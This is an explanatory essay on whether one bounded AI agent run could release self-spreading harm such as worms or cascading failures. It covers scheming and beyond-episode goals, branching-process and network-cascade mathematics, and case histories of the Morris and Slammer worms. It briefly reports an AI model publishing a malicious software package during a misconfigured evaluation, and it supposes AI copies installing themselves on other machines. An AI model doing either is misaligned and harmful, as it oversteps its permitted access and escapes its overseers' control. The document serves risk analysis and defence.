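# Self-propagating harm from a single bounded AI agent run

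## The question: can harm outlive the run that started it?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task by running commands, sending messages and editing files, checking the result of each action before choosing the next. Most agents run for minutes or hours and then stop. Suppose an agent gets into a company's network and copies out customer records in batches. The theft ends when someone switches the agent off. Now suppose a different agent writes a small program that copies itself from computer to computer, releases it and finishes. Switching off that agent afterwards doesn't stop the program from spreading, because it runs independently of the agent. People released self-copying programs without any AI as early as 1988, when the Morris worm appeared.

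Much of the worry about AI catastrophe concerns agents like the record-stealing one, which have to keep acting, perhaps for years and in many places, before the harm becomes enormous. Harm that continues by itself after a single run has had less attention, but it matters for safety work. A developer who shows that a model has no lasting harmful goal has ruled out a great deal, but perhaps not a single run that starts this kind of harm.

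### Runs and episodes

A bounded run is one continuous piece of work by one AI agent instance. When the run ends, that instance does nothing more. An instance is a running copy of a model with its own instructions and working memory. Thousands of instances of the same model may work at once, each in its own run. If an agent schedules a new copy of itself for the next morning, the copy's work is a new run, even if the copy reads the earlier one's notes.

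A run is easy to confuse with an "episode", a term from AI training. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) asks whether an AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. A schemer needs a "beyond-episode goal", a goal that extends past the end of the episode. Whether a goal counts as beyond-episode depends on where the episode ends, and Carlsmith separates two meanings of the word in *Two concepts of an "episode"*.

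The "incentivized episode" is the stretch of time after an action over which training directly punishes the model for failing to optimize. If training ran from January 1 to July 1, 2023, that stretch could be at most six months, because later consequences could not have influenced the training. It could also be much shorter. The "intuitive episode" is a natural-looking unit that ends with a reward, such as a game of chess or one conversation with a user. Carlsmith warns that the two may differ, though developers often assume they are the same. He describes a test in which an agent each day either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. If the intuitive episode is one day, one would expect the agent to take the point. Simple agents trained with policy gradients, a common method, did learn to take it. But Krueger and colleagues (2020), whose results Carlsmith reports,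 found that another method, Q-learning, sometimes produced agents that gave the points away almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignores rewards in future episodes.

A bounded run is neither of these. It is a unit of work, usually after training, and its length does not settle how far ahead the agent's goal reaches. Carlsmith's own example is a model that trains on collecting gold coins within ten minutes and ends up with the goal of maximizing gold coins over all time. Such a model could have ten-minute runs and an unlimited goal. (Carlsmith does think that longer episodes, and training aimed at long tasks, affect the odds of getting beyond-episode goals.)

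How far ahead an agent's goals extend also doesn't determine how long its effects last. An agent that aims only to finish a job by five o'clock can release a program that spreads for years. Plans for the next century need not produce lasting effects if the agent spends its two-hour run formatting a spreadsheet. Carlsmith asks about goals that outlast the episode, and neither a yes nor a no would settle whether harm can outlast the run.

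### The consistency premise

The consistency premise is the claim that an AI could cause catastrophe only by pursuing a harmful goal steadily across many contexts. Few writers state it outright, but many arguments rely on something like it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) lays out the argument from misalignment, one of the most common informal cases for expecting catastrophe from AI. The first premise is that humanity will soon build and deploy a wide range of misaligned agents, meaning roughly agents whose goals conflict with what people want. The second is that such agents would probably pursue several values so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Sceptics reply that slight misalignment would be unsurprising, but the argument requires severe misalignment. This dispute is over which values agents will have and how hard they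 will pursue them, and it leaves out the case of an agent that causes a disaster once and has no further goals.

A mathematical result comes closer to supporting the premise. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) start from the familiar problem that nobody can fully specify human preferences, so AI systems pursue slightly wrong objectives. They establish conditions under which a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes in the world will tend to produce catastrophe. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so they conclude that the danger comes from extraordinary competence rather than incompetence.

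That supports the premise but does not establish it. An agent can do a few hours of competent work without either behaving randomly or pursuing a fixed objective endlessly, and that was all the worm-writing agent needed. Random behaviour can also be dangerous if the environment already contains something that spreads, because one clumsy command may be enough to release it.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split a model's errors into bias, which is the same each time the model repeats a task, and variance, which changes between attempts. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the fraction of the error that comes from variance. A model with a steady harmful goal should score low, since it would fail in the same way each time. Hägele and colleagues found that the effect of model size on error-incoherence differed between experiments, and they think that scale alone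 is unlikely to remove it. They expect that AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour and will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

This is reassuring for some purposes, but error-incoherence measures only how scattered the failures are, not how large any one of them becomes. The same initial failure can stay small or spread, depending on where it happens. The difference matters to developers such as Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which counts the absence of consistent, coherent dangerous goals as a significant but not sufficient reassurance about its models.

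### The argument against the premise

The case that harm can outlive its run has four steps:

1. A run can be harmful without a lasting goal.
2. A harmful run can release a self-propagating effect, a consequence in which each affected machine, market position, component or person can cause further ones to be affected.
3. The effect can sustain itself after the run has ended.
4. The effect can grow to catastrophic scale before people or automatic defences stop it.

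The consistency premise is that there is only one route to catastrophe. If all four steps can occur together, they form another route, and the premise is false. That route may still be improbable, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of the steps. But even a tiny risk per run matters when there are many runs. If each step had a one in a hundred chance, given the steps before it, one run in a hundred million would end in catastrophe, and a billion runs would produce about ten catastrophes. These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody knows the real chances, and they surely differ from step to step.

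The evidence differs for each step. The evidence on harm without a lasting goal comes from work like that of Hägele and colleagues and from records of what agents have done on live systems. The agent need not have formed a goal of its own, since it may have misread an instruction or carried out a malicious one perfectly. The evidence on release comes from controlled experiments and incidents, including the malicious software package that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published in 2026 during a misconfigured evaluation.

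In mathematical terms, an effect can sustain itself only when its reproduction number, R, is above 1. R is the average number of new cases that one case causes. Case reports on computer worms, market crashes and blackouts show whether real systems reach that state and how they leave it.

Whether harm grows to catastrophic scale also depends on the susceptible population and the response time. The susceptible population is all the machines, positions, components or people that the effect could reach, and its size limits the damage. The response time is the time from release until people or automatic defences stop further spread. Loss records are the best evidence here because they show how large such events have become despite defenders' best efforts.

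A process with fixed behaviour can cause a catastrophe if it reaches most of its susceptible population before anyone has worked out what is happening. People who accept the consistency premise will probably dispute this last step, with some reason. Defenders can patch machines, halt trading, disconnect networks and quarantine the sick, and a process with fixed behaviour cannot change in response. An AI that steadily pursued a harmful goal could look for a way round each countermeasure. On this view, a catastrophe requires an adaptive opponent, so persistence matters after all. But defenders need time to adapt, so the disagreement depends mainly on the speed and reach of the process, which people can measure, and much less on what goes on inside the model.

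### How harm spreads after a run

Harm can be widespread without being self-propagating. In fan-out, one action reaches many targets directly, and those targets pass nothing on. For example, a faulty update that a vendor sends to a million computers breaks those computers but does not spread from them to others. The damage is limited by the number of targets the action can reach and does not depend on R. Fan-out can therefore support the claim that a short run may do great harm, but not the claim that the harm keeps spreading.

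A cascade is a chain of failures in which each failure raises the load or pressure on the parts still working. When a power line fails, its current shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload and fail in turn. The run causes the first failure, and the system's own wiring, or margin calls on its traders, causes the rest without anything copying itself. A cascade therefore needs a system already near its limits, and the same initial failure may not spread when the system is under less strain.

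Passive spread happens through fixed code or a physical process, with no reasoning after release. Traditional computer worms spread this way, as do pathogens, which can mutate but have no reasoning to guide them.

In agent-driven spread, copies of the AI, or other AI agents, choose and carry out each further step. An agent might set up a copy of itself on another machine, and that copy might then look for a third machine. Or the agent might send a message that leads other companies' agents to pass it on. This kind of spread is much more adaptable than a fixed worm, because a copy that finds one route blocked can try another.

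It is also a borderline case for the question here. The harm has literally outlived the first run, but the copies are still AIs acting towards goals. If they all work towards one harmful end in thousands of different settings, that looks very much like an AI consistently pursuing a harmful goal across many contexts. A defender of the consistency premise could fairly say that such a catastrophe confirms the premise. The catastrophe would refute only the narrower claim that a single instance must do all the pursuing. Passive spread or a cascade on the same scale would refute the premise outright, because nothing in the process would be pursuing a goal after the release.

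Cases in between are hard to classify. For example, each copy might follow a local instruction and pass it on, with no shared plan and no memory of where it came from. The spread would then use AI reasoning at every step, but it is hard to identify any agent with a lasting aim.

### Two yardsticks of scale

"Catastrophic" needs a number, and the numbers in use lie very far apart.

The legal threshold for catastrophic risk comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage that risk. The threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The number of people was a choice, and an earlier draft set it at more than 100, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. *Trust but Verify*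 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

Besides its thresholds in deaths and dollars, the legal definition requires that the incident involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft. An agent whose honest mistake set off a market crash might do none of these, even if losses far exceeded $1 billion. The statute also leaves "single incident" undefined, so people could dispute whether a worm that hits thousands of firms over several weeks counts as one. The thresholds are useful as a measure of scale without the conditions on conduct.

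The global threshold for catastrophe is the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says a forecasting tournament defined catastrophic risk this way, separately from extinction. With about eight billion people alive, that means over 800 million deaths, about 16 million times the legal threshold. Other studies use different thresholds. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) covers one that used more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts".

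The choice of harm threshold greatly affects the forecasts in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median expert gave 1% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 5% if it is rapid. The smaller event's dollar threshold is a hundred times the one in California law, so a forecast using California's threshold would presumably be higher than 62%. Forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, areas where worms and cascades can occur.

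The argument against the consistency premise may therefore succeed when harm is measured in dollars and fail when it is measured in deaths. A worm that wipes enough computers can cause $1 billion in damage without killing anyone. To kill a tenth of humanity, the same worm would have to stop food, water, power or medicine from reaching people, for long enough and in enough countries at once, while everyone affected tried to restore them. A pathogen could cause that many deaths more directly because it infects people. The argument from misalignment concerns the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which is a higher threshold in at least one respect, because a world that lost a tenth of its people could recover.

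## Theory: when spread sustains itself and how large it grows

Whether a released process could do $1 billion in damage, or kill a tenth of humanity, depends first on how many new cases each case causes. A case can be an infected person, a compromised computer or a failed component. Mathematicians model the early stage of such spread as a branching process, in which each case produces a random number of new cases and then produces no more. *A primer on the use of probability generating functions in infectious disease modeling* (Miller, 2018) lists invasive species and the build-up of mutations in cancerous cells among the other uses of this mathematics. Researchers have made similar estimates for trading and power grids.

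### Below the threshold

Suppose that an agent's run leaves 15 infected computers behind and that each infected computer infects 0.8 others on average. The 15 infect 12 more, the 12 infect 9.6, those infect about 7.7, and so on. The numbers shrink at every step and add up to 75. In general, s starting cases lead to an average total of

s + sR + sR² + sR³ + …

Multiplying the total by R and subtracting the result from the original total cancels every term except the first. This leaves (1 − R) × total = s, so the total is s/(1 − R). The same 15 computers lead to 300 cases at R = 0.95 and 1,500 at R = 0.99.

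Below the threshold, the total number of cases is proportional to the number of starting cases. To do twice the damage, an agent would have to infect twice as many computers itself. This kind of spread is much like fan-out with a multiplier. The multiplier can be large when R is close to 1, so spread that doesn't sustain itself can still do serious harm.

These totals are averages, and individual outbreaks vary widely. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) compares a pathogen with R = 0.1 to one with R = 0.9. Both always die out, but the second can cause much larger outbreaks first. Epidemiologists call these self-limiting outbreaks stuttering chains. A well-documented example is monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo in the early 1980s, for which *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution of Stuttering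 Chains* (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013) estimates an R of about 0.3. By the formula, each introduction from outside then led to about 1.4 human cases on average, including the first.

R can also rise over time. Arinaminpathy and McLean simulated a pathogen that becomes able to spread between people only after several adaptations, most of which bring almost no benefit alone. In one example, 6,173 introductions failed before one took off. Only 0.16% of the outbreaks exceeded two cases, so someone watching the first six thousand would have had little reason to worry. A fixed computer program doesn't adapt like this, but its R can still rise if its environment changes, for instance if many more companies install the software it exploits.

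### Above the threshold

When R is above 1, the average number of cases multiplies by R in each generation, so the terms in the sum grow. The process can still die out early by chance. The first infected computer might infect no others, even if the average infected computer infects 1.5.

Let q be the probability that the line of cases descending from a single case eventually dies out. If the first case causes two new cases, its line dies out only if both of their lines do, which has probability q². If it causes three, the probability is q³. Weighting each possibility by its chance gives

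q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …

where p₀ is the chance that a case causes no new cases, p₁ the chance that it causes one, and so on. The extinction probability is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. As Miller explains, one can also find it by starting with q = 0 and feeding each answer back into the right-hand side. The successive answers are the chances that the line has died out within one generation, two generations, three generations and so on.

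Calculating q requires an assumption about how the number of new cases varies from one case to the next. The usual choice is the Poisson distribution, which describes a case with many independent chances to spread, each small. The equation then becomes q = e^(R(q − 1)). At R = 1.5, the successive answers begin 0.22, 0.31, 0.36 and converge to about 0.417. The spread from one infected computer therefore has about a 42% chance of dying out. The chance that 15 independent lines all die out is 0.417^15, or about two in a million.

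A line that survives its early generations keeps growing until it begins to run out of targets. *Approximating the epidemic curve* (2013) explains the final size from the standpoint of one individual, an approach that makes the classic formula easy to derive. Let z be the share of the susceptible population that eventually becomes infected. Each infected individual makes R potentially infectious contacts on average, at random, so everyone receives an average of Rz such contacts over the whole outbreak. Under the Poisson assumption, the chance of receiving none is e^(−Rz). The people who receive none are the ones who escape, so

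1 − z = e^(−Rz).

At R = 1.5, z is about 0.58. The outbreak starts to shrink once a third of the population is no longer susceptible, because each case then causes an average of 1.5 × 2/3 = 1 new case. Many cases are still active at that point, and further spread from them raises the total to about 58%.

The table applies these formulas to 15 starting cases, assuming Poisson offspring and a large population in which any individual is equally likely to meet any other.

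| R | Chance that one line dies out | Chance that all 15 lines die out | Eventual spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 75 cases on average |
| 0.95 | 100% | 100% | 300 cases on average |
| 1.1 | 82% | 5% | 18% of the susceptible population, if a line survives |
| 1.5 | 42% | 2 in a million | 58%, if a line survives |
| 2 | 20% | 4 in 100 billion | 80%, if a line survives |

In a population of a million, increasing R from 0.95 to 1.1 raises the likely outcome from a few hundred cases to about 176,000. A slight increase in how common a piece of vulnerable software is might be enough to cause that difference.

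Above the threshold, extra starting cases also add little to the final number of infections. *Mathematical analysis of a mouse experiment suggests little role for resource depletion* (2017) derives a final-size formula that includes the number of starting cases, so their effect can be calculated. With R = 1.5 and a million susceptible computers, 15 starting cases lead to about 583,000 infections. Raising the number of starting cases to 1,500 adds fewer than 2,000 infections to that total. Each extra starting case adds about 1.1 infections, compared with 20 at R = 0.95.

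Once an outbreak has taken hold, its final size depends much more on its environment (how many targets are susceptible, how they are connected and how people respond) than on any further effort by the run. The run still has some influence before it ends, because R depends partly on what the agent released and where. But an agent that kept infecting machines by hand for another year would barely change the outcome, which is the main theoretical reason to doubt the consistency premise.

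The formula gives the share of a population that gets infected, so the number infected can be small even when the share is large. *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* includes two simulated outbreaks among 50 individuals, one at R = 1.5 and one at R = 2.5. Both take hold and stop only when most new transmissions reach individuals who have already had the infection. A worm that depends on a rare piece of software could similarly infect most of the few thousand machines that run it, then run out of new machines to infect.

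### Uneven spread

The figure of two in a million depends heavily on the Poisson assumption. In many real outbreaks, most cases infect nobody and a few infect a great many. Even with the same average of 1.5, lines die out early much more often when a few cases do most of the spreading.

Arinaminpathy and McLean use a standard formula for the chance of extinction, 1/Rⁿ for n starting cases, which allows for more variation than the Poisson version. At R = 1.5, the chance is 67% for one line and about 0.2% for all 15. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith use a distribution with an adjustable measure of unevenness, and their monkeypox data suggest that transmission was very uneven. If a process were that uneven but had an R of 1.5, one line would die out about 81% of the time, and all 15 would die out about 4% of the time, compared with about two times in a million under the Poisson version.

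Uneven transmission makes a single release more likely to die out, but each additional release is another chance for spread to take hold. Unevenness also doesn't always limit spread. In *Beyond R0* (2020), the final size depends on the whole distribution of new cases, and a disease with a lower R can sometimes invade more easily and infect more people than one with a higher R. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith find that below the threshold of R = 1, uneven transmission produces more isolated cases and more large chains, but fewer medium-sized ones. A string of isolated cases is therefore weak evidence that the next chain will be short.

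### Highly connected nodes

So far, we have assumed that every target is equally easy to reach. Real spread often follows links between computers or people, such as email contacts or shared accounts. These computers and people are the nodes of a network, and some have far more links than others. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, studied networks where these differences are extreme. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with k links falls off as a power of k, slowly enough that there are always a few hubs with an enormous number of links.

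Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used a model in which infected nodes recover and can catch the infection again. The spreading rate, λ, is the rate of infection along a link divided by the rate of recovery. In a network where every node has about the same number of links, infection persists only if λ is above 1 divided by that number. On an infinite scale-free network, they found no threshold, so an infection could persist however low its spreading rate.

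Hubs lower the threshold because they are both more likely to catch the infection and able to pass it to more nodes. A node with a hundred times as many links is a hundred times as likely to catch the infection from a random link, and can then pass it along a hundred times as many links. The threshold is therefore the average number of links divided by the average of the squared number of links. In a network where 99 of every 100 computers have 4 links and the remaining one has 400, the average is about 8 links. If every computer had 8, the threshold would be 0.125, but with the hubs it is about 0.005, or 25 times lower. As the hubs grow without limit, the threshold falls to zero.

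Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani call this "very bad news" for the internet, but an infection can persist without spreading widely. In their model, the infected share falls exponentially as the spreading rate λ drops. For a network with an average of 6 links per node, their approximate formula gives about 7% of nodes infected at λ = 0.1 and only about 0.25% at λ = 0.05. They thought this could explain why computer viruses in the late 1990s survived for months at very low levels, long after antivirus software was available. Their data covered 814 viruses, none of which they thought had ever grown exponentially. Fast worms such as Slammer soon made that observation out of date.

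Their simulations also began with half of all nodes infected, which is a sensible way to study whether an infection persists but gives little evidence about whether a single release would spread widely. No real network is infinite, and Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* shows that a finite network does have a threshold, because it has a largest hub. Even so, for one realistic pattern of links, a network of about 10,000 nodes had a threshold about a tenth that of an evenly connected network with the same average number of links. The same threshold formula holds if nodes become immune after infection, which is closer to what happens when a computer is patched.

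*Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* (Boguñá, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani) proves that the threshold still vanishes in infinite networks whether hubs link mainly to other hubs or to nodes with few connections, as long as the network has no further structure. However, *Graph Theory and Networks in Biology* describes a highly structured class of scale-free networks that keeps a threshold at any size. In simulations from *Traffic-driven Epidemic Spreading in Finite-size Scale-Free Networks* (Meloni, Arenas and Moreno, 2009), heavier traffic lowered the threshold, but when nodes could handle only so much traffic, the resulting congestion slowed the infection and limited how far it spread.

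These results apply to spread along existing links. A worm that tries random internet addresses can reach any vulnerable machine from any other, so the well-mixed formulas describe it better. Hubs matter more for a process that travels through contact lists or agents that message one another.

### Rare cascades from small shocks

In an epidemic, one infected neighbour may be enough to infect a node. Many failures depend instead on how many neighbours have failed. A bank with twenty trading partners may survive the collapse of one but not of five. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) models this by having each node switch from "off" to "on", which can stand for failing, once at least a fraction φ of its neighbours have switched. Nodes never switch back.

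With φ = 0.18, a node with five neighbours switches as soon as one of them does, because one fifth is more than 0.18. A node with six neighbours needs two. Watts calls a node "vulnerable" if a single neighbour can make it switch. A small shock can grow only through vulnerable nodes at first, so its growth depends on how many further links an average step through them opens up. When that number, which works just like R, is above 1, the vulnerable nodes form a connected cluster that runs through the whole network, and a single failure can set off what Watts calls a global cascade. For a random network with φ = 0.18, the number is about 1.7 when nodes have 4 neighbours on average and about 0.34 when they have 8.

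More connections make this kind of network safer, since each failed neighbour counts for less. Just inside the boundary, most nodes are stable and nearly every shock dies out at once, but the vulnerable cluster still exists. If a shock hits that cluster, failures spread through it until stable nodes have several failed neighbours and fail too. Watts simulated 1,000 random trials with 1,000 nodes and an average of 6.14 neighbours per node. One trial produced a global cascade that reached practically the entire network, while the cascades in the others stayed small.

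Watts describes the shock that set off the collapse as indistinguishable in advance from the shocks that did nothing. This limits what we can learn about the danger of an agent's mistakes from their track record. A thousand harmless errors on a live system are evidence that the next one will probably be harmless, but we can infer very little from them about how bad an exception would be.

In this model, a random push with no competence behind it is enough to start a large cascade if the system is in the right state. Real systems may not often be in that state. Watts assumed random networks, which he admitted are not very realistic, and noted that data on the sizes of real cascades were too scarce to test his predictions. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) adds that real adoption can reach global scale without a sudden cascade from one local shock, even where thresholds play a role.

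Effort matters in Watts's model in a way it doesn't in a well-mixed epidemic. According to *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion*, a large enough set of starting nodes causes large cascades in this model whatever the threshold, but the number required grows with the network. A single agent would have trouble tipping that many nodes one by one, but it could do so by pushing a faulty change to thousands of systems at once. The fan-out would then supply the initial shock, and the cascade would spread it further. Differences in threshold make the network more fragile, because some nodes tip easily, whereas big differences in the number of links tend to make it more robust against random shocks. Hubs that spread an ordinary infection easily are hard to tip when tipping requires a fixed fraction of their neighbours.

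### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modelled two networks that depend on each other in this way. Each node in network A depends on one node in network B, and vice versa. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network.

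The failure begins when a randomly chosen fraction of the nodes in A stops working, which makes their partners in B fail too. The loss also cuts some other nodes in A off from the main body, so they and their partners fail. The losses in B then cut off more nodes there, whose partners in A fail in turn. The damage goes back and forth until no more nodes fail or no sizable connected group is left.

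Buldyrev and colleagues solved the model exactly for random networks. If both networks average k links per node, the system collapses when the fraction of nodes that survives the initial failure drops below 2.4554/k. For k = 4, that is about 61%, so a random loss of about 39% of the nodes destroys the whole system. A single network with the same average number of links would hold together, at least in part, until it had lost 75%. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) contrasts the gradual breakdown of isolated networks with the abrupt breakdown of interdependent ones. For k = 4, the share of nodes still working in the interdependent system drops from about 31% to practically zero at the critical point.

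The collapse is abrupt, but it requires losing 39% of the nodes, which is a large trigger. An agent that had disabled that much of a power grid would already have caused a disaster, even if the failure spread no further. A small trigger can be enough when the networks are sparse. At an average of 2.5 links per node, losing less than 2% of the nodes causes collapse, though networks that sparse are barely connected even before the loss. As with R, the outcome depends more on the state of the system than on the size of the initial failure.

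The model makes the strict assumptions that every node has exactly one partner, that no node has a backup supply, and that the links between partners are random. A hospital with a diesel generator violates the second assumption. But the model also leaves out how electrical load shifts to the remaining lines, which can make a real grid fail sooner. A follow-up with the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), extends the theory to partial dependence and gives an example in which trouble at a single power station blacks out more than half of the system. That trigger is much smaller than the random failure the model would require at ordinary levels of connection. Finite size matters less here than for the scale-free result. In a finite network, the sharp critical point becomes a narrow range in which the system sometimes survives and sometimes collapses,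 and the range shrinks as the network grows.

### The race with the response

None of these results gives the speed of spread. R measures growth per generation, and a generation can last a minute or a month. At R = 1.5, the number of active cases doubles about every 1.7 generations. A process with six-minute generations doubles roughly every ten minutes, and one with 14-hour generations doubles about once a day. Without intervention, both would infect 58% of a well-mixed population, but people have much longer to intervene in the second case.

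If the doubling time is d and the response time is T, the number of active cases multiplies by 2^(T/d) before the response begins. With a ten-minute doubling time, an hour contains six doublings, so the number multiplies by 64. With a one-day doubling time, it multiplies by about 1.03. Fifteen infected computers become 960 in the first case and are still about 15 in the second. If the responders to the fast process take two hours instead of one, the 960 become about 61,000. (The formula holds only early on, while most targets are still susceptible.)

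Public-health planners face the same problem on a longer timescale. *Early detection of cholera epidemics to support control in fragile states* uses a branching model with R = 2.5 and about five days between generations of cases. It starts with three cases at detection and arbitrarily takes 20 as the size at which responders might still contain the outbreak. On average, the three cases lead to 7.5 more and then to almost 19, so the total passes 20 within two generations, or about ten days. That is a workable deadline for a disease with a known treatment. Nobody could organise a comparable response to a worm with six-minute generations unless the defences were already in place and largely automatic.

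The final-size formula also stops applying when defenders act in time. According to *Mathematical models of SIR disease spread with combined non-sexual and sexual transmission routes* (2016), such a formula can be derived only if the chance that a case passes on the infection doesn't depend on when that case occurs. Patches, quarantines and trading halts make late cases less infectious than early ones. So the 58% is best read as the result when the response is absent or too late, and applying it to a defended system would give a far too pessimistic forecast.

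Defenders can end an outbreak without blocking every transmission if they push R below 1. The formula for stuttering chains then applies again, with the currently active cases as the starting cases. Suppose they cut R from 1.5 to 0.8 after one hour of the fast process, when there are 960 active cases. Those cases lead to another 3,840 before the outbreak ends. If the defenders make the same cut after two hours, about 246,000 more cases follow, or 64 times as many, given a large enough population.

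An adaptive agent might push R back above 1 after such a cut. That advantage matters only if the spread is slow enough for people to make the cut, and the number of machines infected by at least one real worm, Slammer, doubled in seconds.

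## Case reports: computer worms from Morris to NotPetya

Computer worms are the best-documented kind of passive spread, because infected machines leave traces in network logs and researchers can analyze the code afterwards. The four worms in the table provide evidence about whether fixed code keeps spreading after release when nobody directs it, how fast it spreads and what ends it. People wrote and released all four, so these cases provide no evidence about whether an AI agent would write and release one.

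| Worm | Release | Machines infected | Speed | Highest loss estimate | What ended the main spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | 2 November 1988 | 1,000 to 6,000, disputed | Across the US overnight | $96 million | Fixes and disconnection over two days |
| Slammer | 25 January 2003 | At least 75,000 | 90% of its targets in ten minutes | No reliable total | A shortage of new targets |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | More than 200,000 | Worldwide within a day | $8 billion | A kill switch, found by accident |
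| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | Unknown, tens of thousands at one company | Whole company networks in minutes or hours | More than $10 billion | Disconnection and a shortage of routes to new networks |

### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell when he began writing his worm in October 1988. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, describes his aim as showing how poor computer network security was. He wanted the program to spread widely while using so little computing time that nobody would notice it. On 2 November he released it from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell.

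The Morris worm got into machines through flaws in two common network programs, by guessing passwords, and through settings that let users of one machine log in to another without a password. Each copy then looked for other machines to enter. It worked on only two kinds of computer, both running a version of the Unix operating system. Nobody controlled it after its release. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, notes that the code contained nothing intended to damage a system and nothing that would stop the worm from spreading.

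Morris knew that multiple copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm, so he had each copy check whether another was already there. But an administrator could have defeated that check by making a clean machine report that it already had the worm, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often copies would reach the same machine. According to Spafford, a computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 infection attempts in seven and a half hours. At one in seven, that many attempts on a vulnerable machine would have left about 32 surplus copies.

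Eichin and Rochlis (1989), members of the MIT group that analysed the worm, found in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that the check also tended to fail on busy machines. Surplus copies made machines busier, which made the check fail more often, and a machine with several copies spread the worm faster. Princeton's main computer crashed. At the University of Utah, the average number of programs waiting to run on one machine reached 100, when fewer than 10 was normal for that kind of machine at night.

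This mistake caused most of the harm, but it also shortened the outbreak. Eichin and Rochlis think the overload was critical to the worm's failure because it made people notice and fight back. A version with a working check might have stayed on thousands of machines for much longer and done little harm to them.

Spafford, writing before Morris had explained himself, warned against guessing at his motive but thought it unlikely that someone had started the worm by accident or meant it to stay small. That fits the court's later account, in which Morris wanted the worm to spread but not to crash computers. The Morris worm is the clearest of the four cases of harm beyond what the releaser intended.

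Morris, the only person who fully understood the worm, tried to stop it within about ten hours of releasing it. When he saw how fast it was multiplying, he contacted a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 the next morning with three steps for blocking it. The warning made almost no difference because overloaded machines and networks delayed it for well over a day.

By 5 a.m. on the first morning, researchers at Berkeley had worked out some interim steps to halt the Morris worm. Their first fix closed only one of its entry routes, and that afternoon staff at Purdue University found that machines with the fix had been reinfected. A Berkeley researcher had identified another route at about 8 a.m., but his email to colleagues went unread for more than 12 hours. Many sites disconnected from the network entirely, which protected them but cut them off from instructions for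 removing the worm. Sites that shut down only their email were also cut off from instructions, and the worm could still get in by other routes.

Most sites were clear by Friday evening, two days after the release, but network monitors recorded infection attempts until early December. A process with R below 1 can continue this way while its last chains of infection die out.

The best-known figure for the Morris worm, 6,000 infected machines, has a very weak basis. On the Thursday night, MIT staff told a television crew that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis call that 10% "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole internet. Some explained the calculation, while others wrote only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

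The US General Accounting Office reported in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) that nobody had officially counted the infected machines, and that not all sites had the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet put the total at 1,000 to 3,000. Spafford's figure of less than 5% of machines also implies fewer than 3,000. But someone at Stanford reported during the outbreak that the worm had infected most of the roughly 2,500 Unix machines on campus. If that was right, Stanford alone had more than 1,250 infections, and the Harvard researcher's lower figure of 1,000 is too low.

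The cost is equally uncertain. The same Harvard researcher estimated total losses of between $100,000 and $10 million. Two government laboratories put their own losses at $72,500 and $100,000, mostly in staff time, so if they were right, the lower figure is too low. The Second Circuit put the cost per site at $200 to more than $53,000. Zalud (1989), in *Viruses*, put the disruption at $96 million, but the article's published summary places the worm in the wrong year. Even $96 million would be less than a tenth of California's $1 billion threshold.

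### Slammer

The Slammer worm began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on a Saturday in January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. It was 376 bytes long, about as many characters as four or five lines of print. Nobody has publicly identified its author, and nothing suggests anyone steered it after release. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed the outbreak, partly from recordings of the traffic that reached an unused block of internet addresses.

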